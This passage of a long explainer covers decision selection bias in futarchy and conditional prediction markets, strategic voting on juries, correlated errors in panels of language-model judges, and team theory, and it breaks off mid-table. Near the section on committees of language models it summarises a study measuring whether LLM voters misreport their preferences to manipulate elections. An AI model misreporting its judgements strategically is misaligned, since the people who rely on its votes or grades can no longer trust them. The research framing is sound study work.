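Another remedy is to announce when the decision will be made, so that traders needn't worry that it will be based on later news. *Decision Selection Bias* adds that the organisation should read the prices over a short period that everyone knows about, and pay extra for information just before then, so that anything that would otherwise emerge during the period comes out beforehand.

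An organisation that doesn't know when it will want to decide can add the option of waiting. In the daily-draw version, it would hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with contracts on A, on B and on "wait". A contract on B would stand only if the organiser chose B immediately, so it would be worth 59¢. Waiting would be worth about 72¢, because half the time the news comes first and raises the chance of heads to 0.84, and the other half the organiser has to flip A at 0.60.

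Alexander (2026), in *Mantic Monday*, proposes that people bet now on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. In his example, there is a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil before an election. The economy would grow 3 points more under the Democrats either way, but a boom would make a Republican win more likely:

| | Growth if Democrats win | Growth if Republicans win | Chance that Republicans win |
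|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| Oil | 10% | 7% | 90% |

Ordinary conditional markets would predict growth of 5.3% under the Democrats and 3.9% under the Republicans, a gap of only 1.4 points. On election eve, everyone will know about the oil, and the gap will be 3 points in either case. Traders forecasting the election-eve prices should therefore predict averages of 6.25% and 3.25%, which have the right gap. Alexander acknowledges that the method fails if voters are still acting on information that traders don't have. For example, many people might each have noticed their own finances improving before any statistics showed it.

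### Bids that settle the choice

Defenders of futarchy also argue that the premium disappears for any bid that would itself trigger the option. Suppose you think a coin has a 40% chance of heads, and the organiser will flip it if the price closes above 50¢. Paying 45¢ looks safe, because if the price ends above 50¢, somebody has probably learned something good about the coin, and otherwise you get your money back. But suppose you push the price from 49¢ to 51¢ yourself, moments before the close. The organiser will flip the coin because of your bid, but you have learned nothing new about the coin, so you have paid 51¢ for a contract worth 40¢. Traders should therefore push an option into first place only if they think it is the best one.

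If so, the premium would inflate the prices of options that are unlikely to win, without changing which one wins. A hospital might see a surprisingly high price for amputating a patient's leg, because traders know that the hospital would amputate only if the scans showed a particular result. The price would be a poor guide to how well amputating the leg today would work, but no trader would want to bid it high enough to win.

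The argument works only if no news can arrive between the bid and the decision. In the daily-draw version, a trader can lift B from 59¢ to 61¢, above A, and expect a profit, because the news has an even chance of arriving before the close and turning the bet into a refund or a sure win. B would lead the market whenever its chance of being the good coin was above about 43%, compared with 60% for A. The defence therefore depends on the same condition as Hanson's reply. It also gives traders a reason to delay their honest bids until the last minute.

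### The Bronze Bull

Most of these examples have a confounder from outside the market, such as a trick coin or a foreign leader. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) argues that traders can create one themselves. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull for Times Square, a monument to prosperity that would do slightly more harm than good. If traders come to believe that markets approve such extravagance only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy. That raises the price of the approval contract, which gets the bull approved. Conversely, the market might reject a useful bailout because traders would read its approval as confirmation that a crisis was coming.

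Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that welfare is 0.7 in good times and 0.2 in bad, and that the bull lowers it by 0.1 in both. The market approves the bull with probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad. The chance of good times is then 0.8 given approval and 0.2 given rejection, so the contracts are worth:

- with the bull: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.50
- without the bull: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

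The bull wins by 0.2, although its effect is −0.1. Traders who understand this still can't profit by pricing the bull on its effect alone, for the same reason that the well-informed trader in the rescue example loses money.

The calculation takes the 80% and 20% as given, but those figures probably couldn't last in a market where closing prices alone determine approval. They can't last if all the traders have the same information, because the prices then depend only on what everyone knows, so approval can't be more likely in good times than in bad.

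Suppose one trader learns that times are good, so that welfare will be 0.6 with the bull and 0.7 without it. She could buy approval contracts until their price rises from 0.50 to 0.60, paying about 0.55 on average and gaining 0.05 on each. Or she could buy rejection contracts, which start at 0.30, until their price exceeds that of approval contracts. Even if other traders have already bid approval up to 0.60, she would pay only about 0.45 on average. Her bid stops the bull, so each contract is worth 0.70 and she gains 0.25, five times what she would gain by trading in line with the shared belief about bulls.

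But she needs enough money to move the price the whole way. If she falls short, the market approves the bull and she gets a refund, whereas even a small purchase of approval contracts would have earned her something. The Bronze Bull article says such beliefs persist because they let informed traders put all their money on the branch that is likely to happen, instead of tying up half of it in the other one. So a thin market with many small traders might still approve the bull, but probably not one where informed traders can borrow freely.

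A false belief can also persist in the price of the losing option. When closing prices alone determine the choice, the choice adds no information beyond those prices, so a winning price that reflects all public information isn't biased by selection. But if everyone knows which option will lose, contracts on that option will never pay out, so their price need not be accurate. Traders may go on believing that rejecting the bull would signal a slump, because no one can make or lose money on that belief.

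### Prices that count only when a coin decides

Randomising removes confounding from a market, as it does from an adviser's records. Dynomight suggests the organiser roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get refunds and the organiser does whatever seems best, which can include following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip picks the option. Since the bets count only when the choice is random, the prices should equal the causal values.

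Hanson prefers a method with smaller losses. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted, because cancelling a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the random draw, and in the Bronze Bull example they would. If random rejections share a contract with ordinary ones, they only dilute the bias, as in the firm's pooled records, and the price without the bull rises only from 0.30 to 0.31. A separate contract that counts only after a random rejection would be worth 0.60, because the market was about to approve those cases and 80% of them come in good times. The difference between that price and the 0.50 price for approval is exactly the 0.1 loss from the bull.

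For decisions that nobody would leave to chance, Hanson has suggested relying on accidents that resemble a coin flip, such as very close elections. Bets on what each candidate would do in office could be cancelled unless the vote was nearly tied. Dynomight points out that a near tie may itself have effects, such as riots if the loser refuses to accept the result.

If the bets rarely count, however, a manipulator rarely pays for moving the price. In an example from the Bronze Bull article, two firms compete for a government contract. The bets count only 1% of the time, when a coin flip picks the winner. Otherwise, officials choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. The worse firm, Pork, Inc., can raise its price by buying its own contracts in the market. It then wins the work through the officials 79.2% of the time and loses its bets only 0.5% of the time, when the coin picks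 Pork. It could therefore lose up to 0.792 / 0.005, or about 158, times the value of the work to it on those bets and still break even.

Another trader could win that money by betting against Pork, but would have to tie up money in a bet that almost always ends in a refund. Suppose a 50¢ contract is worth 60¢ if the bet stands, which happens 0.5% of the time. The trader ties up 50¢ to earn 0.05¢ on average, a return of 0.1%, and a savings account might pay more than that.

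*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* replies that everyone can make larger bets. An organiser who wants to spend $10,000 attracting traders to a market that counts once in 1,000 times could offer them $10 million. An insurer covering many such markets could provide that sum for little more than $10,000, since it would almost never have to pay. Readers of the post added that an organiser could open 1,000 markets at once and announce that one, picked at random, will count and the rest will be refunded. Traders could then use the same money in all of them.

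A reader of the Bronze Bull article proposed "lottery collateral", which would give traders the same advantage. A company would sell claims that pay $1 only if the random draw makes the bets count. If that happens 0.5% of the time, each claim should cost about half a cent. The trader who wants to buy a 50¢ contract could then put up half a claim, which costs 0.25¢, instead of 50¢ in cash. The average profit is still 0.05¢, but that is now a 20% return, the same as if the bets always counted.

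This would answer the objection about tied-up capital, provided that the company can pay if it loses the draw. Manipulation would still be possible, since Pork could buy the same claims, but Pork's opponents could bet just as cheaply. Hanson found in an earlier model that a trader's wish to distort a price has no effect if everyone knows how strong that wish is, because other traders adjust for it. If they can't tell how much of the buying reflects such a wish, the price becomes less accurate, though not skewed in a predictable direction. The organisation also has to keep its promise to follow the coin flip, which was a difficulty with randomised payments to experts too.

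Randomising doesn't settle which option market prices should favour in Newcomb's problem. In the discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, one reader considered a predictor who can't foresee the random draw and fills the box according to what the agent would otherwise do. The chance of finding the million is then the same whichever option the coin lands on. The only stable outcome is that both prices fall to zero and the agent takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. If the predictor can foresee the coin flip, the million is there exactly when the coin lands on taking one box, so the prices lead the agent to take one box.

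### Evidence from real markets

Few organisations have used conditional prices to make decisions, so there is little direct evidence. Markets that only inform the public show how hard the prices are to interpret. In 2022, traders betting internet points in one such market put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought most of the gap probably reflected the danger of NATO and Russian planes clashing. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had realised, and the two prices don't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

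The largest test of conditional prediction markets inside a company took place at Ford in the 2000s. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied it along with internal markets at Google and a third firm. Ford employees bet on whether customers would like possible new car features, and a bet counted only if Ford tested the feature with ordinary market research. Settling the bets would have shown employees which features Ford had tested and how well they did. Ford grew uneasy about this and changed the rules partway through, so that traders were betting on one another's opinions.

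Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that traders had been too optimistic about features with low and intermediate prices. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that decision selection bias may be the cause. An employee might think a built-in vacuum cleaner was a silly idea, but reason that if Ford bothered to test it, the managers must know something in its favour. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the finding well. Prices could be compared with results only for the features Ford tested, and if traders had correctly allowed for Ford's choice of what to test, those prices should have matched the results on average. That they were too high suggests ordinary over-optimism, or that traders gave Ford's managers too much credit.

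Alexander reported in January 2026 that prediction markets had grown from millions to billions of dollars a month, but that sports betting made up 81% of the volume at Kalshi and 37% at Polymarket, the two leading exchanges. He still considers conditional markets the best reason to think prediction markets could change how people make decisions. Prediction markets also face legal obstacles, including a 2026 Minnesota law that makes them a crime.

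The main users of futarchy itself are cryptocurrency projects. Many of them are run by the holders of a digital token, who vote on how to spend a shared treasury. Under futarchy, traders instead set one price for the token if a proposal passes and another if it fails, and the project adopts the proposal if the first price is higher. The Bronze Bull article grants that this may suit cryptocurrencies, whose value depends largely on confidence. If approving a monument makes people more confident, the approval itself raises the token's price.

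*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to exploit such a system, mostly through invented examples. Hanson advises organisers not to let information arrive between the price and the decision, but in an open system anyone can write a proposal that makes this happen. One example asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign. The campaign would be worth $1.2 million to the token holders if a major exchange joined, which has a 20% chance of happening, and $100,000 otherwise. Funding it would lose the project $280,000 on average. But if the exchange's answer is due before the market closes, traders will price the proposal as if the exchange had agreed, because if it refuses, the proposal will probably fail and they will get refunds.

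In the example, the token must be worth 2% more if the proposal passes, and an exchange that has definitely agreed adds exactly that much. Any real chance of the campaign passing without the exchange would therefore keep the price too low, which the post partly acknowledges by calling its calculation simplified. If the exchange always answers in time, only the good campaign passes. The trick would do damage only if the threshold were lower or the gain from the exchange were larger.

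In another of its examples, which doesn't involve confounding, a company that supplies a service to the project asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth only $100,000, and threatens to withdraw the service if the proposal fails. Paying would lower the token's value from 1.00 to 0.99, but refusing and losing the service would lower it to 0.965. Given the threat, the market's prices correctly favor paying. The project would do better still with a known policy of never paying, since nobody would then have a reason to threaten it, but a market that compares the two outcomes of a single proposal can't establish such a policy.

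The post concludes that futarchy needs human reviewers to reject abusive proposals, even though reviewers could favour their own. In the discussion below, a token holder replied that selection bias can protect a project. Someone had asked Kleros, a cryptocurrency project, to hire him as a developer at an inflated salary while Kleros was cutting costs. The salary might have cost 1% or 2% of the token's value, but the holder would have priced the token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal passed, because approval would show that Kleros was willing to accept such proposals. The post's author answered that removing the bias by randomising would also remove this protection.

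## Why should a committee member assume that their vote decides?

A committee member has to ask which choice is best if their vote decides the outcome, just as a trader whose bid would trigger an option has to ask what the option is worth if that happens. The classic theory of voting assumes that committee members ignore this question.

That theory goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 why a group might decide better than its members. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each member of an odd-numbered committee independently finds it with the same probability, above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the committee grows. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a committee of three and 98.8% in a committee of eleven.

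This result, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes *sincere voting*, which means that each member votes for whatever looks best on their own evidence, as if nobody else had a vote. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that it is generally not rational for everyone to vote sincerely, even when they all want the same thing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, reached a similar conclusion about elections. As with the unanimous jury described earlier, the fact that a vote is pivotal can be evidence about the right answer.

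### A jury of three

Suppose three jurors think a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each privately receives a signal that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They vote in secret at the same moment. The court convicts if all three vote guilty and otherwise acquits. The jurors care only about reaching the correct verdict, and they consider convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad.

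A juror whose signal points to innocence puts the chance of guilt at 20%. If the other two vote sincerely, her vote is pivotal only when both of them saw signs of guilt:

- P(pivotal) = 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16
- P(guilty | pivotal) = 0.128 / 0.16 = 0.80

In the only case where her vote matters, the defendant is probably guilty, so she should vote to convict. This follows from ordinary causal reasoning. Let U be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a mistake. Her vote has no influence on the other two, so causal theory gives each combination of their votes its usual probability. In 84% of cases the court acquits whatever she does, so those cases cancel out when she compares her options:

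E[U | do(vote guilty)] − E[U | do(vote not guilty)] = P(pivotal) × (gain from convicting when pivotal) = 0.16 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.096

The juror's evidence comes from the other jurors' votes, so unlike the rescue adviser, she doesn't use the action being judged, her own vote, as evidence. She has to condition on the others' votes for the jury to do well, even though she doesn't cause them.

Her reasoning depends on the others being sincere. If all three jurors reason as she does, they convict everyone. The table compares several ways of voting:

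| Rule and votes | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, all follow their signals | 0.8% | 48.8% | 75.2% |
| Unanimity, one always votes guilty and two follow their signals | 4.0% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Unanimity, all always vote guilty | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Unanimity, balanced strategic voting | 7.9% | 37.0% | 77.6% |
| Majority, all follow their signals | 10.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% |

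In the balanced case, jurors with a guilty signal always vote guilty, and jurors with an innocent signal vote guilty two times in seven. A guilty vote is then twice as likely if the defendant is guilty (6/7) as if the defendant is innocent (3/7). Two such votes multiply the odds of guilt by four, and an innocent signal divides them by four, so a pivotal juror with an innocent signal has no reason to prefer either vote. This is an equilibrium because no juror can do better by changing only their own votes.

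### Unanimity and wrongful conviction

In this example, strategic voting makes wrongful convictions ten times as common as sincere voting does, even though the unanimity rule is meant to protect the innocent. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that the problem can get worse as the jury grows. With twelve jurors and the same signals, a juror who sees signs of innocence votes guilty 81% of the time in equilibrium, and the jury convicts 14% of innocent defendants and acquits 37% of guilty ones. Neither error rate approaches zero as the jury grows, though both would if conviction required a fixed share of the votes short of unanimity.

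Whether jurors should vote sincerely under the unanimity rule depends on how bad they consider a wrongful conviction compared with a wrongful acquittal. Suppose the three jurors consider it more than four times as bad. They will then convict only if they are more than 80% sure of guilt. A pivotal juror with an innocent signal is only 80% sure, so she will vote to acquit, as her own evidence suggests. Sincere voting is therefore rational, and in exactly this case unanimity is also better than majority rule for sincere jurors. With twelve jurors, a wrongful conviction would have to be about a million times as bad for sincere voting to be rational under unanimity, because eleven guilty signals and one innocent signal put the odds of guilt at 4¹⁰ to 1.

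Majority rule can also make sincere voting irrational. It doesn't in the example above, because a juror is pivotal when the other two disagree, and their signals cancel out. But suppose a guilty defendant produces a guilty signal 90% of the time and an innocent one produces it 40% of the time. A juror who receives a guilty signal puts the chance of guilt at 69%. But the other two jurors rarely disagree when the defendant is guilty, so their disagreement is evidence of innocence. If the others vote sincerely, a pivotal juror with a guilty signal should put the chance of guilt at only 46% and vote to acquit.

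Austen-Smith and Banks concluded that nobody had yet shown, for rational voters, that majorities always do better than individuals. In 1998, Andrew McLennan supplied much of what was missing, for committees whose members all have the same interests. The best plan for how each member votes given each signal must be an equilibrium, because if one member could improve the result by voting differently, the plan wouldn't be the best. So if sincere voting would make a large committee almost certain to be right, some equilibrium must do at least as well.

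Other equilibria can be much worse. If all three jurors always vote not guilty, none of them can change the verdict alone, and the jury is right half the time. Improving one member's choice at a time can leave a group stuck, as it did with the two departments' software. In the table, the best available plan under unanimity has one juror always vote guilty, but the jurors have to agree on who that will be. The theorem also doesn't cover jurors who disagree about how much proof a conviction needs.

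### Mistrials and deliberation

In serious criminal cases, 49 American states require unanimity both to convict and to acquit, and any other vote produces a hung jury rather than an acquittal (Povilonis 2026). Peter Coughlan's reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), adds mistrials and limited communication to their model. With either addition, sincere voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then does better than any other rule.

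Mistrials change the result because they make a vote pivotal in two situations instead of one. Suppose a hung jury leads to a fresh trial with three new jurors, as many times as necessary. If everyone votes sincerely, 52% of trials reach a verdict, and 98.5% of the verdicts are correct. Consider again the juror with an innocent signal:

- If the other two vote guilty, her guilty vote convicts someone who is guilty with probability 0.8. A not-guilty vote sends the case to a new trial, which will eventually reach the right verdict with probability 0.985.
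- If the other two vote not guilty, her not-guilty vote produces an acquittal that is right with probability 0.985. A guilty vote leads to a new trial, which is exactly as likely to end correctly.

The juror therefore has no reason to vote against her signal, but nearly half of all trials end without a verdict. A jury of twelve who voted independently on their own signals would hang 93% of the time, so a jury of that size that is required to be unanimous can hardly work unless its members talk first.

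If the jurors have the same standard of proof, they can solve the problem by talking before they vote. Each can announce their signal honestly, and they can then work out which verdict the combined evidence supports and all vote for it. With three jurors, this gives 89.6% correct verdicts under either unanimity or majority rule, because the jurors have already agreed on the verdict when they vote.

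Jurors with different standards may have reason to lie. Suppose one juror would convict at a 15% chance of guilt, while the others require at least 50%. She sees signs of innocence but considers saying she saw signs of guilt. Her claim changes the verdict only if exactly one of the others saw signs of guilt. In that case the true chance of guilt is 20%, which is above her 15% standard, so she lies. So the argument about pivotal votes also applies to what jurors say in deliberation. Feddersen said in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity seemed not to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

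Discussion may also fail to produce agreement. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) gave language models the roles of twelve film jurors, with character profiles and eight items of evidence, and had them vote after every twelve turns of debate. In 18 runs with GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, 17 juries hung and one acquitted. Telling the Llama jurors to be open-minded raised the average number of changed votes from two to six per run, but all three of those juries still hung. Each set-up had only three runs, and the models were old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

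### Do people vote this way?

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the jury model in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). The "red" jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the "blue" jar held seven blue and three red. The experimenters picked a jar at random, and each student in a group of three or six privately drew a ball from it. The group then voted on which jar it was. In the unanimity version, the group's answer was "red" only if everyone voted red.

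Among students who drew blue, about 36% in groups of three and 48% in groups of six voted red anyway. In equilibrium, the figures would be 31% and 65%. Students thus voted against their own evidence more often in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than the theory predicts.

In equilibrium, groups of six would wrongly answer "red" more often than groups of three, 19% of the time compared with 14%, but in the experiment they did not. There was moderately less strategic voting than predicted, which makes a large difference when six people all have to agree. Even if everyone who drew red voted red, the observed voting rates imply wrong "red" answers about 17% of the time in groups of three and 7% in groups of six. In another version, students held a straw poll before the real vote, and most revealed their draw honestly, as Coughlan's argument about communication requires.

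Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that voters who know less than others, and don't favor either candidate for other reasons, can strictly prefer to abstain even when voting takes no time, effort or money. They called this the *swing voter's curse*. These voters would pick one candidate if they had to vote, but if their vote decides the election, it may well be cancelling the vote of someone who knows more.

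Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Palfrey tested this in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2010). Seven voters had to identify a jar, and each had a one-in-four chance of learning for certain which it was. With a coin breaking ties, the group is right 93% of the time if the uninformed voters all abstain, and 76% of the time if they all guess at random.

An uninformed voter is more tempted to vote when one jar is known to be more likely, as in some of the experiments, where its probability is 5/9. If the other uninformed voters abstain, her vote for that jar raises the group's chance of being right by 1 percentage point through the cases where nobody knows the answer, but lowers it by 8 points through the cases where she ties with the only person who does. If every uninformed voter voted for that jar, the group would be right just 59% of the time.

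Most uninformed voters in the experiment abstained, even when one jar was more likely. In other rounds, two or four computerised partisans always voted for the same jar. Uninformed voters should then sometimes vote for the other jar, to cancel the partisans' votes and leave the decision to the informed. When the jars are equally likely, the equilibrium is to do this about 34% of the time against two partisans and 75% against four. Participants did vote against the partisans, more often when there were four, but they didn't compensate fully. People evidently can act as if their vote decides, at least after practice in a simple game with known odds, but jurors don't get such practice.

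### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

So far the committee has voted on a single question. Courts often have to answer several connected ones, and a majority can then contradict itself even if every member is consistent and sincere. Suppose a defendant must pay damages if there was a valid contract *and* the defendant broke it. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Must pay? |
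|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Legal scholars called such cases the doctrinal paradox. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied the general problem, which they called the discursive dilemma, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). They proved that no voting procedure can accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always give complete and consistent answers.

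A court can avoid this problem by no longer treating the questions equally. It can vote on the two premises and derive the verdict, in which case the defendant pays, or it can vote only on the verdict, in which case the defendant doesn't. Suppose each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, and each judge is right about each premise 80% of the time. Voting on the premises then leads to the right verdict in 90.1% of cases, and voting on the verdict does so in 89.1%. The difference is larger when the defendant should pay, with voting on the premises right 80% of the time and voting on the verdict right 70%, because a judge who is wrong about either premise votes for the wrong verdict.

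Voting on the premises also gives the judges a reason to be insincere. Judge B thinks the defendant shouldn't pay, but B's sincere vote that the contract was valid helps make the defendant pay. By voting against validity as well, B would change the majority on that question and get the verdict B believes in, but would be using a vote about the contract to express a view about damages.

### Committees of language models

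The juror's inference about guilt relied on the other two making errors independently. If the other two always receive the same signal, perhaps because they trust the same witness, their two guilty votes provide only as much evidence as one. A pivotal juror with an innocent signal then puts the chance of guilt at 50% instead of 80%. Shared errors weaken Condorcet's theorem for the same reason.

Developers now often use panels of language models to grade answers or check facts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly:

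k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding any number of similar judges would not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

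Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. But the same pattern appears in tests with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

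Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, explain why adding models stops helping. In their basic model, each judgement combines a part that all the voters share with a part of the voter's own. A large committee averages out the individual parts but not the shared one. If each voter is right with probability p, and ρ measures how much of the judgement is shared, then the error rate of an ever larger majority approaches

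Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as finding errors in programs and in mathematical solutions, and estimated ρ at about 0.6 for models from different families. For voters who are right 80% of the time, that leaves an error rate of about 14% however many of them vote. Asking the same model several times was almost useless, as its answers had a median ρ of 1.00.

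Unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote. This can happen if models' errors coincide more on bad cases than on good ones, because when one model misses a flaw, the others are likely to miss it too. A court or company that treats each vote as independent evidence will be most confident when approval is unanimous, even in these cases.

Li and Hai suggest choosing the number of votes required for approval based on how serious each kind of mistake is and on the measured correlations. On held-out cases, this cut the expected loss by 16% compared with majority rule. Most of the improvement came from allowing for the seriousness of mistakes, and less than a fifth came from allowing for correlations. The method assumes that each model votes the same way whatever the rule. If the models adjusted their votes to the rule, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors do, the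 designer would have to allow for that when choosing the rule.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) measures one kind of adjustment using 600 small elections. For each election, the evaluator knows the result of sincere voting and every false vote that would get a voter a better result, and can therefore distinguish sincere models from those that manipulate successfully and those that try and fail. Strategic voters in these elections misreport their preferences to get a result they prefer. The juror who votes against her own signal, however, wants the same verdict as everyone else, so a model could be classed as sincere in such elections and still vote strategically on a jury.

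## What happens when firms separate knowledge from authority?

Each juror has some of the evidence and a vote. Firms often divide knowledge and authority less evenly. An engineer may know why a product keeps failing, while a director who has never used it decides whether to recall it. The director can ask the engineer for advice or let the engineer decide. Either can go wrong if the two have different goals, but dividing up knowledge causes trouble even when everyone's goals are the same.

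### Teams with one goal

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied that simpler case in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In their sense, a team is a group whose members share one aim but hold different information. Team theory attributes a firm's difficulties to the cost of passing on and processing information, and assumes that nobody has a reason to lie, as Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) note in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*

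A team's plan gives each member a rule for turning what they know into an action. A plan is *person-by-person optimal* if no member could improve the team's expected result by changing only their own rule. It is the *team optimum* if no set of changes, by any number of members, could improve it. Every team optimum is person-by-person optimal, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose two divisions together earn 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. If both choose B, neither gains by moving alone, as with the two departments' software. A division head who gives the other a probability p of choosing A expects 10p from A and 6(1 − p) from B, and so stays with B unless p is above 3/8. (AI agents that learn together can get stuck in the same way.)

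In 1962 Radner found conditions under which a team can't get stuck like this. As Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015) explain in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, his result covers *static* teams, in which no member's action affects what another member knows. The team's cost must also be strictly convex and continuously differentiable in the members' actions, which roughly means that its graph is a smooth bowl. At any point except the bottom, at least one member can lower the cost by changing only their own action. The choice between A and B doesn't meet the condition because there are no options in between.

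The bowl has to be smooth, or departments that adjust separately can get stuck above the lowest cost. Suppose two departments each choose a number, and the total cost is (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² + 3|x − y|. The cost is zero if both choose 1 and 2 if both choose 0. But when both are at 0, a department that moves up slightly on its own saves about 2 per unit and adds 3 per unit for the mismatch, so neither moves. They get stuck because the mismatch charge puts a crease in the bowl where x equals y. If the firm charges for the square of the mismatch instead, a small step by one department adds almost nothing to the mismatch charge, and the two work their way up to 1.

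Later researchers weakened Radner's technical requirements, as *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) recounts. Radner also showed that if the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the cost is quadratic, the team has an optimal set of linear rules, in which each member's action is a weighted sum of what that member has observed. But according to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

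### When an action is also a message

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen gave a counterexample showing how much depends on the team being static. A quantity X follows a bell curve with mean 0. The first member sees X exactly and can shift it, but the shift carries a penalty. The second sees the shifted value with noise added and can shift it again without penalty. The team then incurs a further penalty equal to the square of the value that remains. Suppose X has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty for the first member's shift is 0.04 times the square of the shift.

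If both members use linear rules, the lowest possible cost is 0.96, which two pairs of rules achieve. The first member leaves 96% of X in place in one pair and 4% in the other. Both pairs are person-by-person optimal, since the best reply to a linear rule here is also linear.

The first member could instead move every positive X to +5 and every negative X to −5. The second can nearly always tell these two values apart despite the noise, and cancel them. The average distance of X from zero is 3.99, so the average squared shift is 25 + 25 − 2 × 5 × 3.99, or about 10.1. The total cost is therefore about 0.04 × 10.1 = 0.40, less than half the best linear result.

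In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) describe the first member's action as both changing the quantity and telling the second member something about it. The two-point rule sends a clearer message by forcing the signals further apart, as *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) points out. Similarly, a purchasing department that rounds every order to one of two standard sizes wastes some stock, but the warehouse can tell which size was ordered even if the form is smudged.

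Radner's theorem doesn't apply because the second member's information depends on what the first one did. The difficulty would disappear if the second member could also see the original X, since the first could do nothing and the second could cancel X exactly, without penalty. More generally, Gupta and colleagues note that linear rules are again optimal in bell-curve, quadratic teams if anyone whose information depends on another member's action also knows what that member knew.

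Nobody has a formula for the best rules in Witsenhausen's problem, even with two members. Zhu and Başar studied longer chains, in which each middle member must use a single action both to read the previous signal and to send the next one. With three members, they found a case where three linear plans each outperformed similar plans. As they varied the initial uncertainty about X, the best of the three changed abruptly at two points.

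### Yes men

Members of a real firm may also have aims of their own. In Prendergast's model, a worker estimates a number whose true value nobody will ever learn. The firm can't use the usual payments for accurate forecasts, so it pays the worker for coming close to the manager's estimate. How much the firm loses depends on what the worker can find out about the manager.

Let the true number θ have mean 0 and variance 1. The worker observes s, which is θ plus an error. The manager's own view, m, is θ plus another error. The worker also picks up a hint h of the manager's view, which is m plus a third error. All three errors are independent and have variance 1. The worker could report either of two things:

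- the best estimate of θ: 0.4s + 0.2h
- the best prediction of m: 0.2s + 0.6h

In the first, each weight is proportional to the precision of the evidence, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The precision of s is 1, and the precision of h is 1/2 because the hint contains both the manager's error and its own. What everyone knew at the start has a precision of 1, which brings the total to 2.5, so the weights are 1/2.5 on s and 0.5/2.5 on h. In the second, the manager's error is part of what the worker wants to predict. The weights a on s and b on h must leave a prediction error that is uncorrelated with both s and h, which requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 3b = 2.

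A worker who reports the best estimate of θ misses the manager's view by an average squared error of 1.0. The yes man misses it by only 0.6 and earns more. But as an estimate of θ, the yes man's report has an average squared error of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the honest one. Even a manager who knows exactly how the worker arrived at the report, and combines it with her own view as well as possible, gains little from it:

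| What the manager uses | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Her own view only | 0.50 |
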